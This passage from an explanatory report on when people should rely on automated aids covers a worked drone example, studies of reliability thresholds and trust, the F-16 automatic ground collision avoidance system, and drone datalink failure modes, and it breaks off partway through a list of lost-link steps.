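The invented drone succeeds in 95% of its tasks when its datalink is good, which is 80% of the time, and in 40% when the link is degraded. Suppose a success is worth 10 points, a failure costs 40, and the alternative of postponing the task is worth 2. The drone must then be at least

(2 + 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 84%

reliable to be worth using. Its overall success rate is exactly 84%, so an operator who knows only this figure has no reason to prefer the drone or the alternative. Always relying on it earns

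0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 40 = 2.0 points

per task, the same as never using it.

An operator who watches the link can do much better. With a good link, relying on the drone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points. With a degraded link it is worth 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 40 = −20 points, so the operator should postpone the task and take the 2 points. The average is

0.80 × 7.5 + 0.20 × 2 = 6.4 points

| Policy | Average points per task |
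|---|---|
| Never rely on the drone | 2.0 |
| Always rely on it | 2.0 |
| Rely on it unless the link looks degraded, but notice only half of degraded links | 4.2 |
| Rely on it only when the link is good | 6.4 |
| Always rely on a drone whose link never degrades | 7.5 |

Eliminating the weakness completely would raise the average from 2.0 to 7.5 points. An operator who recognises it every time raises the average to 6.4 with the same drone, which is 80% of that improvement. An operator who always relied on the drone would need it to succeed 92.8% of the time to match that 6.4 average. If its performance with a good link stayed the same, its success rate with a degraded link would have to rise from 40% to 84%. Recognising a failure mode can therefore substitute for removing it, and a display of link quality may well cost less than a better radio.

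Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If r is the share of degraded links that the operator notices, and f is the share of good links that the operator mistakes for degraded ones, the average for this drone is

2 + 4.4 × (r − f)

An operator who notices half of the degraded links and never doubts a good one earns 4.2 points. An operator who postpones tasks at random has equal r and f, and gains nothing by postponing.

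The operator also needs only a rough estimate of the loss from a failure, which is usually the hardest number to estimate, because the success rates with a good link and a degraded one are both far from the threshold. Relying on the drone with a good link and postponing with a degraded one is the best policy for any loss between about 3.3 and 150 points. An operator who knows only the overall success rate has to know whether the loss is above or below 40.

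The average of 6.4 points depends on the operator being able to postpone the task, for 2 points, whenever the link degrades. If the only alternative were remote control over the same bad link, worth perhaps −15 points, the average would fall to 3.0. Recognising the problem would then earn the operator only 1 point more per task than always relying on the drone.

Some experimental evidence suggests that greater transparency can partly make up for lower reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* measured how often people accepted an aid's correct advice. When the aid was moderately transparent, people accepted correct advice less often from the less reliable version. When it was highly transparent, reliability did not significantly affect how often they accepted correct advice. But people using the highly transparent aid were worse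 at rejecting wrong advice when the aid was more reliable.

### The 70% rule of thumb

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for a general reliability threshold in research on diagnostic aids, which detect or classify something and leave the decision to a person. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis et al., 2012) reports that their review covered 16 studies in which people could see the raw evidence, knew that the aid was imperfect and could be compared with people working unaided. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance or made no significant difference, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

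Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to display warnings from a program called Conflict Probe on air traffic controllers' radar screens. The program predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, and controllers generally thought it gave too many false alarms. The researchers dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison, added newer ones, and measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was statistically significant. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they got a similar crossover of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

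The evidence is weaker than even that interval suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that any aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar flying tasks. Without them there would be no crossover to estimate. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped, and aids with almost the same reliability had very different effects. In one of the flying studies, an aid that was right 60% of the time and prone to false alarms made performance much worse, while an aid that was right 67% of the time helped greatly in an artificial search task.

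Reliability is also hard to measure. Conflict Probe is correct whenever it gives no alert for two aircraft that stay a safe distance apart, but there are so many such pairs that someone has to decide which ones to count. The program scored above 72% when Rein and colleagues counted all the correct non-alerts in the data, and below 39% when they counted none. The same problem affects any alarm for a rare danger. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a baggage alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time, well above 70%, even though it misses every threat.

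The 70% figure is best read as a summary of how people fared with certain aids in the experiments of the time, and the reliance rule gives no reason to expect one threshold for every task. Later experiments broadly support the point that poor aids can do harm. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with 400 trials for each kind of aid and 400 with none. An aid that was right half the time, and so contained no useful information, made their correct answers slower than having no aid, apparently because even a useless suggestion takes time to deal with. An aid that was right 82% of the time did not make their correct answers significantly faster, although there was some benefit for difficult shapes.

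*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports a more encouraging result from a visual search task in which an augmented-reality headset pointed out targets. People were more accurate with cues that were wrong 17% of the time than with no help, though less accurate than with perfect cues. The paper connects this shortfall with the lumberjack effect, in which the more an aid helps when it is right, the more damage it does when it is wrong. If so, L may grow as p does. A drone that succeeded 92.8% of the time would be worth no more than the original if the loss from each failure rose from 40 points to about 101.

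### Why a poor aid can do harm

In theory, a diagnostic aid should never make a decision worse, because the person can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that extra information cannot lower the expected result for someone who uses it perfectly, so any harm must come from how people use it. The paper separates an AI system's effect into the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, which is never negative, and a penalty for using it badly. The AI makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the value.

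Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when both come from the same source. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test result triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. An AI system then reports that the disease is more likely than the doctor first thought, but its report is based on the same test result. If the doctor treats the report as new evidence and triples the odds again, they become 9 to 4, or 69%. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% will now treat this patient, although the AI has added no information. The AI read the test correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

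In Amin and colleagues' model, the best arrangement depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is small, even people who don't account for it benefit from the AI's advice. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When it is large, the combination is never best, so the person should work alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should work alone once it is strong. The model predicts that if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using its advice, the AI will eventually do better alone in every case.

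These theoretical results cover one kind of mistake, and people make others, such as giving good advice too little weight. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on an aid as it became more reliable, but not as much as its reliability warranted. As a result, a person with a very good aid typically does better than they would alone but worse than the aid would alone, which *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes as a general finding. An aid that uses different evidence from the operator may still be a better choice than a more accurate one that uses the same evidence. For a drone operator, that could mean preferring a second sensor to a program that analyses the video they already see.

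### Relying the right amount on the wrong tasks

The stricter standard of appropriate reliance mentioned earlier requires people to accept advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this standard judges decisions by facts nobody had at the time. The drone fails in 4 of the 80 tasks with a good link. Under the stricter standard, the operator over-relied on it in those 4, even though relying on it was the best choice in all 80.

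Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the chance that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's recommendation)

Guo and colleagues then calculate four scores. The baseline is what someone would earn by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between them case by case. The third score is the most anyone could earn while following the AI as often as people actually did, and the fourth is what people earned. The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third score and the fourth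 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They express both losses as a share of the distance from the baseline to the benchmark.

The drone fits this scheme if we treat relying on it as following the AI and postponing as following the person. The baseline is 2.0 points and the benchmark is 6.4, so an operator can gain at most 4.4 points by choosing case by case.

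| Operator | Tasks left to the drone | Average points | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only when the link is good | 80% | 6.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Notices half of the degraded links | 90% | 4.2 | 50% | 0% |
| Always relies | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Postpones a random 20% of tasks | 80% | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |

The last operator uses the drone exactly as often as the best operator but gains nothing from it, so a trainer who looked only at how often each relied on the drone could not tell them apart.

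Measuring the losses in points also avoids exaggerating harmless differences in behaviour. When the machine and the alternative are worth the same, an operator who always relies on the machine does no worse than one who never relies on it.

Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't improve the results further, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis also found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. General reminders to trust it less would not have helped much,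 because people needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from teamwork. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review did. The third experiment asked people to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss, so deciding first did not help them tell when the AI was right.

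These figures depend on what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved, which is hard to know when every case is different. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker could have known every pattern in the data, including those that arose by chance. This probably overstates the discrimination loss, although they report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

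### How the threshold moves during a flight

The amount of trust pilots need in a machine to leave it in control seems to change with the stakes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of Canadian tests from 2021 to 2023. The company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat aeroplane with a system that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, while a pilot in the cockpit or at a ground station stood ready to take over. Two test pilots and three engineers later looked at cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated how much they had trusted the system at each point and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In the model the researchers used, the person intervenes when the trust needed rises above the trust they have.

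The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during the take-off run as speed, vibration and workload increased, and pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the system. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off made pilots trust the system less, even when the movement was safe. The threshold fell again once the aircraft had climbed high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It was highest during landing, which demands precise control close to the ground.

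Most of this fits the reliance rule. Pilots have time to recover from a mistake at altitude but may not from one just above the runway, so L is larger there and the machine has to be more reliable. The pilots also sometimes took over during taxiing, when the risk was lowest, because the system accelerated and braked more gently than they would have and they grew impatient. The rule can account for this too, because the threshold is high whenever the alternative is nearly as good as success with the machine. The engineers wanted to see the system behave as designed, so they had less reason to mind its slowness.

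To measure how the aircraft responded, the testers sometimes had to rock it back and forth at increasing speeds. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was. This result is harder to justify, because they knew the system could control the aircraft more finely. Being in control seems to have reassured them for reasons that had little to do with whether they or the system flew better.

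The study can illustrate a changing threshold, but it can't show how large the changes are. Five people made their estimates long after the flights, based partly on signs such as when the pilot had disengaged the system. Because the estimates already reflect interventions, they can't provide independent evidence that a high threshold causes them. Five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit.

### Stated trust and actual use

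If people chose machines by the reliance rule, their trust in a machine would not be enough to predict whether they used it, because trust is mostly a judgement about p, and use also depends on the stakes and the alternative. In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley tested the connection between trust and use. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute simulation trials in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor the aircraft's systems and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

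Aviators scored higher when they used the automation more. Their scores were 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of the time it was on, although they did not report a lower workload. Neither their general tendency to trust technology, measured beforehand, nor their trust in this automation, measured after each trial, predicted how much they used it. Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust did report more trust in the automation, so the questionnaires were at least consistent with each other.

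The aviators' task mattered much more. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51. Both tasks needed continual attention. They handed over communications in 25 trials and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. They tended to leave the automation on for longer when they had switched it on without a prompt.

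Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between general trust and use, since it would have had to be about 0.5 to reach statistical significance. But a wider review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found that the average correlation between people's trust in automation and their use of it was quite low. Increases in reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as they raised use.

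Some of this gap is reasonable for people with four jobs to do, since, as Chiou and Lee pointed out, relying on a machine can free them to do something more important. That could also explain why, as Wickens and Colcombe note, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do the aided task better by ignoring it.

The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to the aviators. But the aviators may just as well have failed to notice the difference in a few five-minute trials, and the study can't separate these explanations. The aviators also decided for themselves when to use the automation, so the study can't show that using it caused all of the improvement in their scores. Still, watching what operators do with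 a machine is a better way to find out whether they will use it than asking how much they trust it, which predicts use poorly.

### Losses that an average hides

Expected value does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare huge ones if the average is the same. Suppose that 99 of every 100 drone failures lose 10 points and the other loses 3,010, perhaps because the drone hits someone. The average loss is still 40, and always relying on the drone is still worth 2.0 points per task. But an operator who always relied on it would have an 85% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a disaster, and would then have earned about 6.8 points per task and probably think the drone was well worth relying on. Operators who estimate L from their own experience will usually underestimate it, so the figure has to come from a wider record or from an analysis of what could happen.

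People may reasonably refuse a gamble that is favorable on average if it could end in a disaster they can't recover from. A company that goes bankrupt can't offset the loss with gains from later tasks. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for this kind of choice. One simple approach is to set a limit on the chance of the worst outcome, reject any option that exceeds it, and use the reliance rule to choose among the rest.

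Losses can also arrive together. Suppose an operator always relies on 100 of the invented drones, each doing one task. The total averages 200 points in the long run, whether or not the links degrade together. If they degrade independently, about 20 will be degraded at any time, and the total will usually be between about −170 and 570. If all the drones use the same relay, their links are all good 80% of the time, when the total averages 750 points, and all degraded the other 20%, when it averages −2,000. Someone who tested a single drone would find 84% reliability in both cases and couldn't tell whether the losses would arrive together. Watching the relay helps only if the alternative can handle 100 tasks at once.

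A software fault can affect a whole fleet, even one with no shared radio equipment, because every copy of the software fails in the same conditions. AI models carry a similar risk, since thousands of people may rely on the same one. A mistake that would be tolerable from one adviser may do far more harm when every office receives it on the same day.

The figures also depend on whose gains and losses they include. A drone's operator may be far from anyone it could hurt and may face only some lost time and an awkward report if it fails, while the same failure could kill someone living under its flight path. The operator and the resident can agree about how reliable the drone is and still disagree about whether to use it, as soldiers near a target may disagree with the crew of the drone overhead. In the Canadian tests, a pilot in the cockpit had more to lose from a bad landing than an engineer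 watching from the ground.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses gives a figure for the whole group, but it can justify a large benefit to some people at the expense of a serious risk to others. For a person who gains nothing from the machine and would lose nothing without it, both G and M are zero, and the threshold becomes

L ÷ L = 100%

If a person bears the risk of a machine's errors and gets none of the benefit, no improvement short of perfection would make the machine worth using from their point of view. Better reliability figures don't address their objection to carrying a risk for somebody else's benefit. The people who want to use the machine would have to protect that person from the loss or give them a share of the gain, and even then the person might fairly expect to have been asked first.

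## How fighter pilots came to accept automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on its F-16 fighters since 2014, briefly takes control from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Unlike someone living under a drone's flight path, the pilot who bears the risk of the machine's errors is also the person it may save. Even so, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on pilots' reluctance to use automation, describes "fierce resistance" to the system from pilots.

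### From prediction to recovery

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, too busy to notice the danger, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

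Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
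5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

In May 2016 a trainee with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness in a hard turn over the American Southwest. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the trainee woke, heard his instructor repeating "recover" and saw the ground coming up fast. He started to pull up, but the aircraft was already rolling upright by itself.

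### Why warnings were not enough

Older F-16s had a system that warned the pilot to pull up, but the pilot had to fly the recovery. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the warning usually came late or at very low altitude, and that some warnings were false. Niedober and colleagues credit ground warnings with greatly reducing collisions with the ground in aviation as a whole. But a study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the accident rate had not changed even though many warning systems had been added.

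An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Frequent false warnings also lead pilots to turn the warning system off. Better sensors could reduce false warnings but not solve a timing problem that engineers found when they measured how early an automatic recovery could start before pilots objected.

### Measuring the nuisance budget

A nuisance activation is one the pilot considers unnecessary or too early. To find out what counted as too early, the engineers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and start a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had been when they started each recovery, which helped identify recoveries started sooner or later than intended.

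Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define the nuisance budget as the time between the point when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the point when the hardest recovery the aircraft can make will only just clear the ground. In the tests, this budget was 1.5 seconds.

Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger. An aircraft flying level 100 metres above a plain may be safe, while one diving almost vertically at 1,000 metres may be unable to pull up in time. A measure based on time accounts for speed and direction as well as height.

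A warning could not work because it would have to come too early for pilots to accept. Previous research had found that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a warning has to come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. Pilots regard anything more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as a nuisance. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to wait for the pilot to react.

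The engineers still needed some of the 1.5 seconds to allow for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the prediction of how the aircraft would recover. Pilots similarly leave more room when visibility is poor or the air is turbulent. The recovery also had to use much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, since a gentler one would have to start earlier.

An obvious weakness of the test is that the pilots knew they were flying at a hillside and had prepared for it. Pilots in combat might be comfortable starting a recovery later, in which case they would find the system more intrusive than the testers did, while more cautious pilots would find it less intrusive.

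### What the ranking gives up

The designers followed three principles, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions. The order determines what the engineers do when the principles conflict. For example, starting every recovery earlier would protect pilots against larger errors in the map, but it would also take the controls from pilots who were flying low on purpose. Because not impeding the mission ranks above avoiding collisions, the engineers had to keep to the 1.5 seconds and accept that some recoveries might start too late.

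The opposite choice makes sense for baggage screening, where an officer can open a few hundred harmless bags to avoid missing a threat. Suppose 600 fighters each fly 200 hours a year, and the system is needed to prevent a crash twice a year across the whole fleet. If it also activated wrongly once in every 1,000 flying hours, there would be 120 false activations a year, and fewer than 2% of all activations would be genuine. A pilot flying 200 hours a year would experience a false activation every five years on average and a genuine one every 300 years, so most pilots would only ever experience false ones.

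Pilots can also switch the system off, so a version that prevents more crashes while it is on may prevent fewer overall. A version that prevented 98% of crashes and was always on would do better than a perfect version that pilots turned off for 5% of their flying, even if crashes were equally likely at any time. In practice, pilots annoyed by early activations would probably turn the system off for low flying, when they need it most. The ranking may therefore lead to few or no additional deaths, though that depends on how many pilots would have turned off a system that activated earlier.

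Designers also had to decide how much control pilots should keep during a recovery. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, on how testing changed the design. Pilots insisted on final authority, so at first they could always override the automatic recovery. But an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The final design stops the pilot from rolling the aircraft or turning its nose sideways during a recovery, although the pilot can pull up harder. To cancel the recovery, the pilot can press a switch on the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force. This leaves the pilot with the final say but makes it harder for a disoriented pilot to undo the recovery by accident.

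### What the test pilots said

Before the system entered service, Joseph Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. They found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots said it didn't activate sooner than they would have acted themselves.

It also helped that the pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests. The recovery was familiar because they had been trained to do the same thing, roll to wings level and pull 5 g. Chevrons, a pair of arrowheads on the display in front of the pilot, helped too by showing when an activation was approaching.

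In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the same pilots to mark their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, against what they thought the system could do. The eleven who did so tended to start with too little trust and end just below the line where trust matched capability. They described this remaining doubt as healthy scepticism, which is part of their training. Because the pilots estimated both trust and capability themselves, the graph shows only that they felt well calibrated.

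A single mark, like a single rating of a detector, can combine two kinds of trust. When Niedober and colleagues asked engineers to guess where pilots would put themselves, one engineer marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it wouldn't interfere with the mission. False alarms were prominent in the interviews, which suggests that the pilots' early worries were mostly about interference.

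Reputation affected trust as well. Some people blamed the system for not preventing a crash when the aircraft didn't have it, and some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. Several thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but considered themselves too competent to need it. That attitude could lead to disuse even among pilots who think the system works well.

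These 15 pilots had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them unusually positive. The interviews also can't establish which feature caused the trust, because the pilots encountered the low false alarm rate, familiar manoeuvre and helpful display together.

### Operational pilots and confirmed saves

Ordinary squadron pilots had much less experience with the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots. The pilots' trust was related to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. Only about 12% had experienced an activation. The others must have relied largely on training, the system's record of not interfering with their flying, and what they had heard about it.

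Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* also describes the Air Force's plan for a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust developed. In the study's first year, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about how they had formed their opinions of the system, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed their behaviour (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). Stories matter because most pilots will never see the system in action. A squadron can learn from one pilot's rescue, much as operators can pool their experience of rare failures.

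The slides published by ASASI mention four confirmed saves and attribute pilots' growing trust to the system's visibility, its transparent design, extensive interviews with pilots and repeated improvement. Ocho's instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, praised the system after seeing it work in a rescue, but he still spoke of the testing needed to ensure it was "not going to interfere with what we're trying to do". When the two men visited in 2016, the test squadron was working on fixes for problems found in the field.

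The official count has risen to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the head of its Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports three more saves, all of F-22s, a newer fighter.

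Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but less certain when the pilot might have recovered anyway. The count also doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't give a success rate by itself.

The engineers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents of this kind, and the Air Force Research Laboratory now goes further, saying that it can prevent 98% of them. Operational experience is too limited to confirm this. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts would establish with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was above about 78%. Establishing 98% would take nearly 150 successes in a row. The claim therefore rests on flight tests and analysis of past accidents, and it depends on the assumption that pilots will keep flying as they did before.

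### Do the chevrons encourage lower flying?

The chevrons might undermine that assumption. They appear at the left and right of the display when the system detects a possible collision, move towards each other, and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. They give the pilot a chance to recover first, but they also show how much closer to the ground the pilot can go, and a fighter pilot under attack has good reason to use any advantage.

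Test pilots disagreed strongly about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Developmental test pilots typically wanted them off, while operational test pilots typically wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest that developers could use the chevrons to calibrate test pilots' trust and then leave them off for everyone else. Squadron pilots would then have to accept the system largely on the testers' word, without the cue that had helped the testers understand it.

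Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. These comments are reason to take the risk seriously, but they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of fighter pilots, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The comments were also about the whole system, so a pilot might fly lower because of the automatic recovery and pay no attention to the chevrons.

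Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment that could separate the two. Some pilots would fly a simulator with chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare how far each group's altitude changed from its usual level. Including a group with no automatic recovery would show how much of any change came from the recovery.

People sometimes take more risks when they have better protection, but the extra risk would have to be very large to cancel the system's benefit. If it prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many otherwise fatal situations to crash as often as they would without it. If it prevents only 80%, five times as many would be enough. Bolder flying could also cause historically rare kinds of accidents, to which the 98% figure wouldn't apply. Flying lower might even be worthwhile in combat if it helps a pilot avoid a missile, although the designers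 did not intend pilots to rely on the system in this way.

### How far the case generalises

Other forces are adopting the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system moved to the F-35 in 2019, Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a September 2026 article in Aviation Week. These decisions show that commanders think it is worth having, but their pilots may not trust it, particularly if an aircraft's terrain map or handling leads to more nuisance activations.

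Auto GCAS is unusually easy to trust appropriately. It only prevents collisions with the ground, it rarely intervenes, and hardly any pilot disputes its purpose. A pilot needs to believe that it won't interfere with normal flying and that it will probably work in an emergency, and neither belief has to change much from minute to minute. A drone operator, by contrast, may have to decide many times in a flight whether to rely on the drone. For an AI system that writes reports or proposes plans, there is no single moment when everyone can agree that it should intervene.

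Pilots could also switch the system off, which helped because it gave the designers a practical reason to avoid annoying them. Operators who have to use whatever their employer installs can't put the same pressure on designers, and may instead work around a machine that interrupts them.

The method behind the nuisance budget could be useful elsewhere. Engineers can measure when skilled people would act for themselves and have the machine wait until about that point, provided that people already do the task and that waiting still leaves time to succeed. For example, a car maker could measure when drivers brake and set automatic emergency braking to start slightly later. But even avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because other aircraft move and fighter pilots often fly close to each other on purpose. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a companion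 system to prevent these midair collisions.

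## Datalink integrity as an accepted weakness

Auto GCAS carries its map and computer aboard the aircraft, so it can save a pilot without help from the ground. A remotely piloted drone can't be as self-contained because it depends on its datalink. Engineers can improve the link but can't prevent every failure.

Armed forces accept this weakness because remote control keeps crews out of danger and lets them work from another continent, and because cheap drones can do a great deal of damage. In some parts of the front in Ukraine, they cause up to 70% of battlefield casualties, according to QOSHE's *America's Drone Delusion* (2025).

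### Loss, delay, corruption and deception

Datalink integrity, strictly speaking, means that data arrive unaltered. A link can also fail because data arrive late or never arrive.

| Failure | What happens | What the operator sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Messages stop arriving | A blank screen, a warning or a frozen picture | Assuming that the drone has crashed, or that a frozen picture is live |
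| Delay | Messages arrive late | A moving picture of the recent past | Steering as if the picture were current |
| Corruption | Messages arrive altered | Broken images, impossible readings or a plausible wrong number | Believing the plausible wrong number |
| Deception | False information arrives that looks genuine | A normal screen | Believing all of it |

A datalink can fail in one direction while still working in the other. If commands stop reaching the drone but its video still gets through, the operator can see clearly but the aircraft doesn't respond. If the video stops but commands still get through, the screen goes blank while the drone detects nothing wrong and continues with its last instructions. An operator with a blank screen therefore can't assume that the drone has begun its emergency routine.

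Some delay is unavoidable over long distances. A satellite in geostationary orbit is 35,786 km above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down. Sending a command and receiving the picture of its effect takes at least 0.48 seconds, and the equipment adds more. If the total is 1.5 seconds, a drone flying at 100 metres per second covers 150 metres before its operator sees the result of a command. Operators can learn to allow for a steady delay, but a varying one is harder. Air forces have often had a second crew near the runway handle take-offs and landings over a direct radio link.

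Designers can have the receiver discard most corrupted messages, so that the operator sees a brief gap in the data instead of a wrong altitude. The sender attaches a check number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. About one randomly corrupted message in 65,536 passes a 16-bit check, and about one in 4.3 billion passes a 32-bit check.

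Cryptographic authentication similarly lets the receiver reject forged messages, but it can't establish that a genuine message is accurate. For example, a drone that has miscalculated its position will send the wrong position even if the link works perfectly.

### Why a frozen picture is worse than a blank one

When video stops, some displays keep showing the last image. A still image of an empty road looks just like live video of one, so the operator may go on steering by it or tell soldiers that the road is clear when it no longer is. A blank screen shows the operator nothing, but it gives them a reason to stop relying on the drone.

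The invented drone example illustrates how much a misleading screen reduces the benefit of teaming. As before, the drone succeeds in 95% of tasks with a good link and 40% with a degraded one, and the link is degraded in 20 of every 100 tasks. Suppose that the screen sometimes looks normal when the link is degraded.

| Degraded links that look normal | Tasks with a normal screen | Drone's success rate on those tasks |
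|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95% |
| A quarter | 85 | 92% |
| Half | 90 | 89% |
| All | 100 | 84% |

The drone is the same in every row, but the predictive value of a normal screen changes. If every degraded link looks normal, watching the screen predicts success no better than knowing the drone's overall success rate. Because the extra failures seem to happen with a good link, the operator may also begin to distrust the drone when the link really is good. A simple counter showing the age of the latest image would prevent much of this, although it couldn't expose false information that arrives on time.

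### What a drone does when contact ends

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed vehicle's programming makes it do when contact with its operator ends. The details vary, but a large drone typically goes through these steps:

1. A timer on board measures the time since the last valid message. Short gaps are normal, so at first the drone carries on.
2. When the gap passes a set limit, the drone treats the link as lost and keeps trying to reconnect, using a backup radio if it has one.
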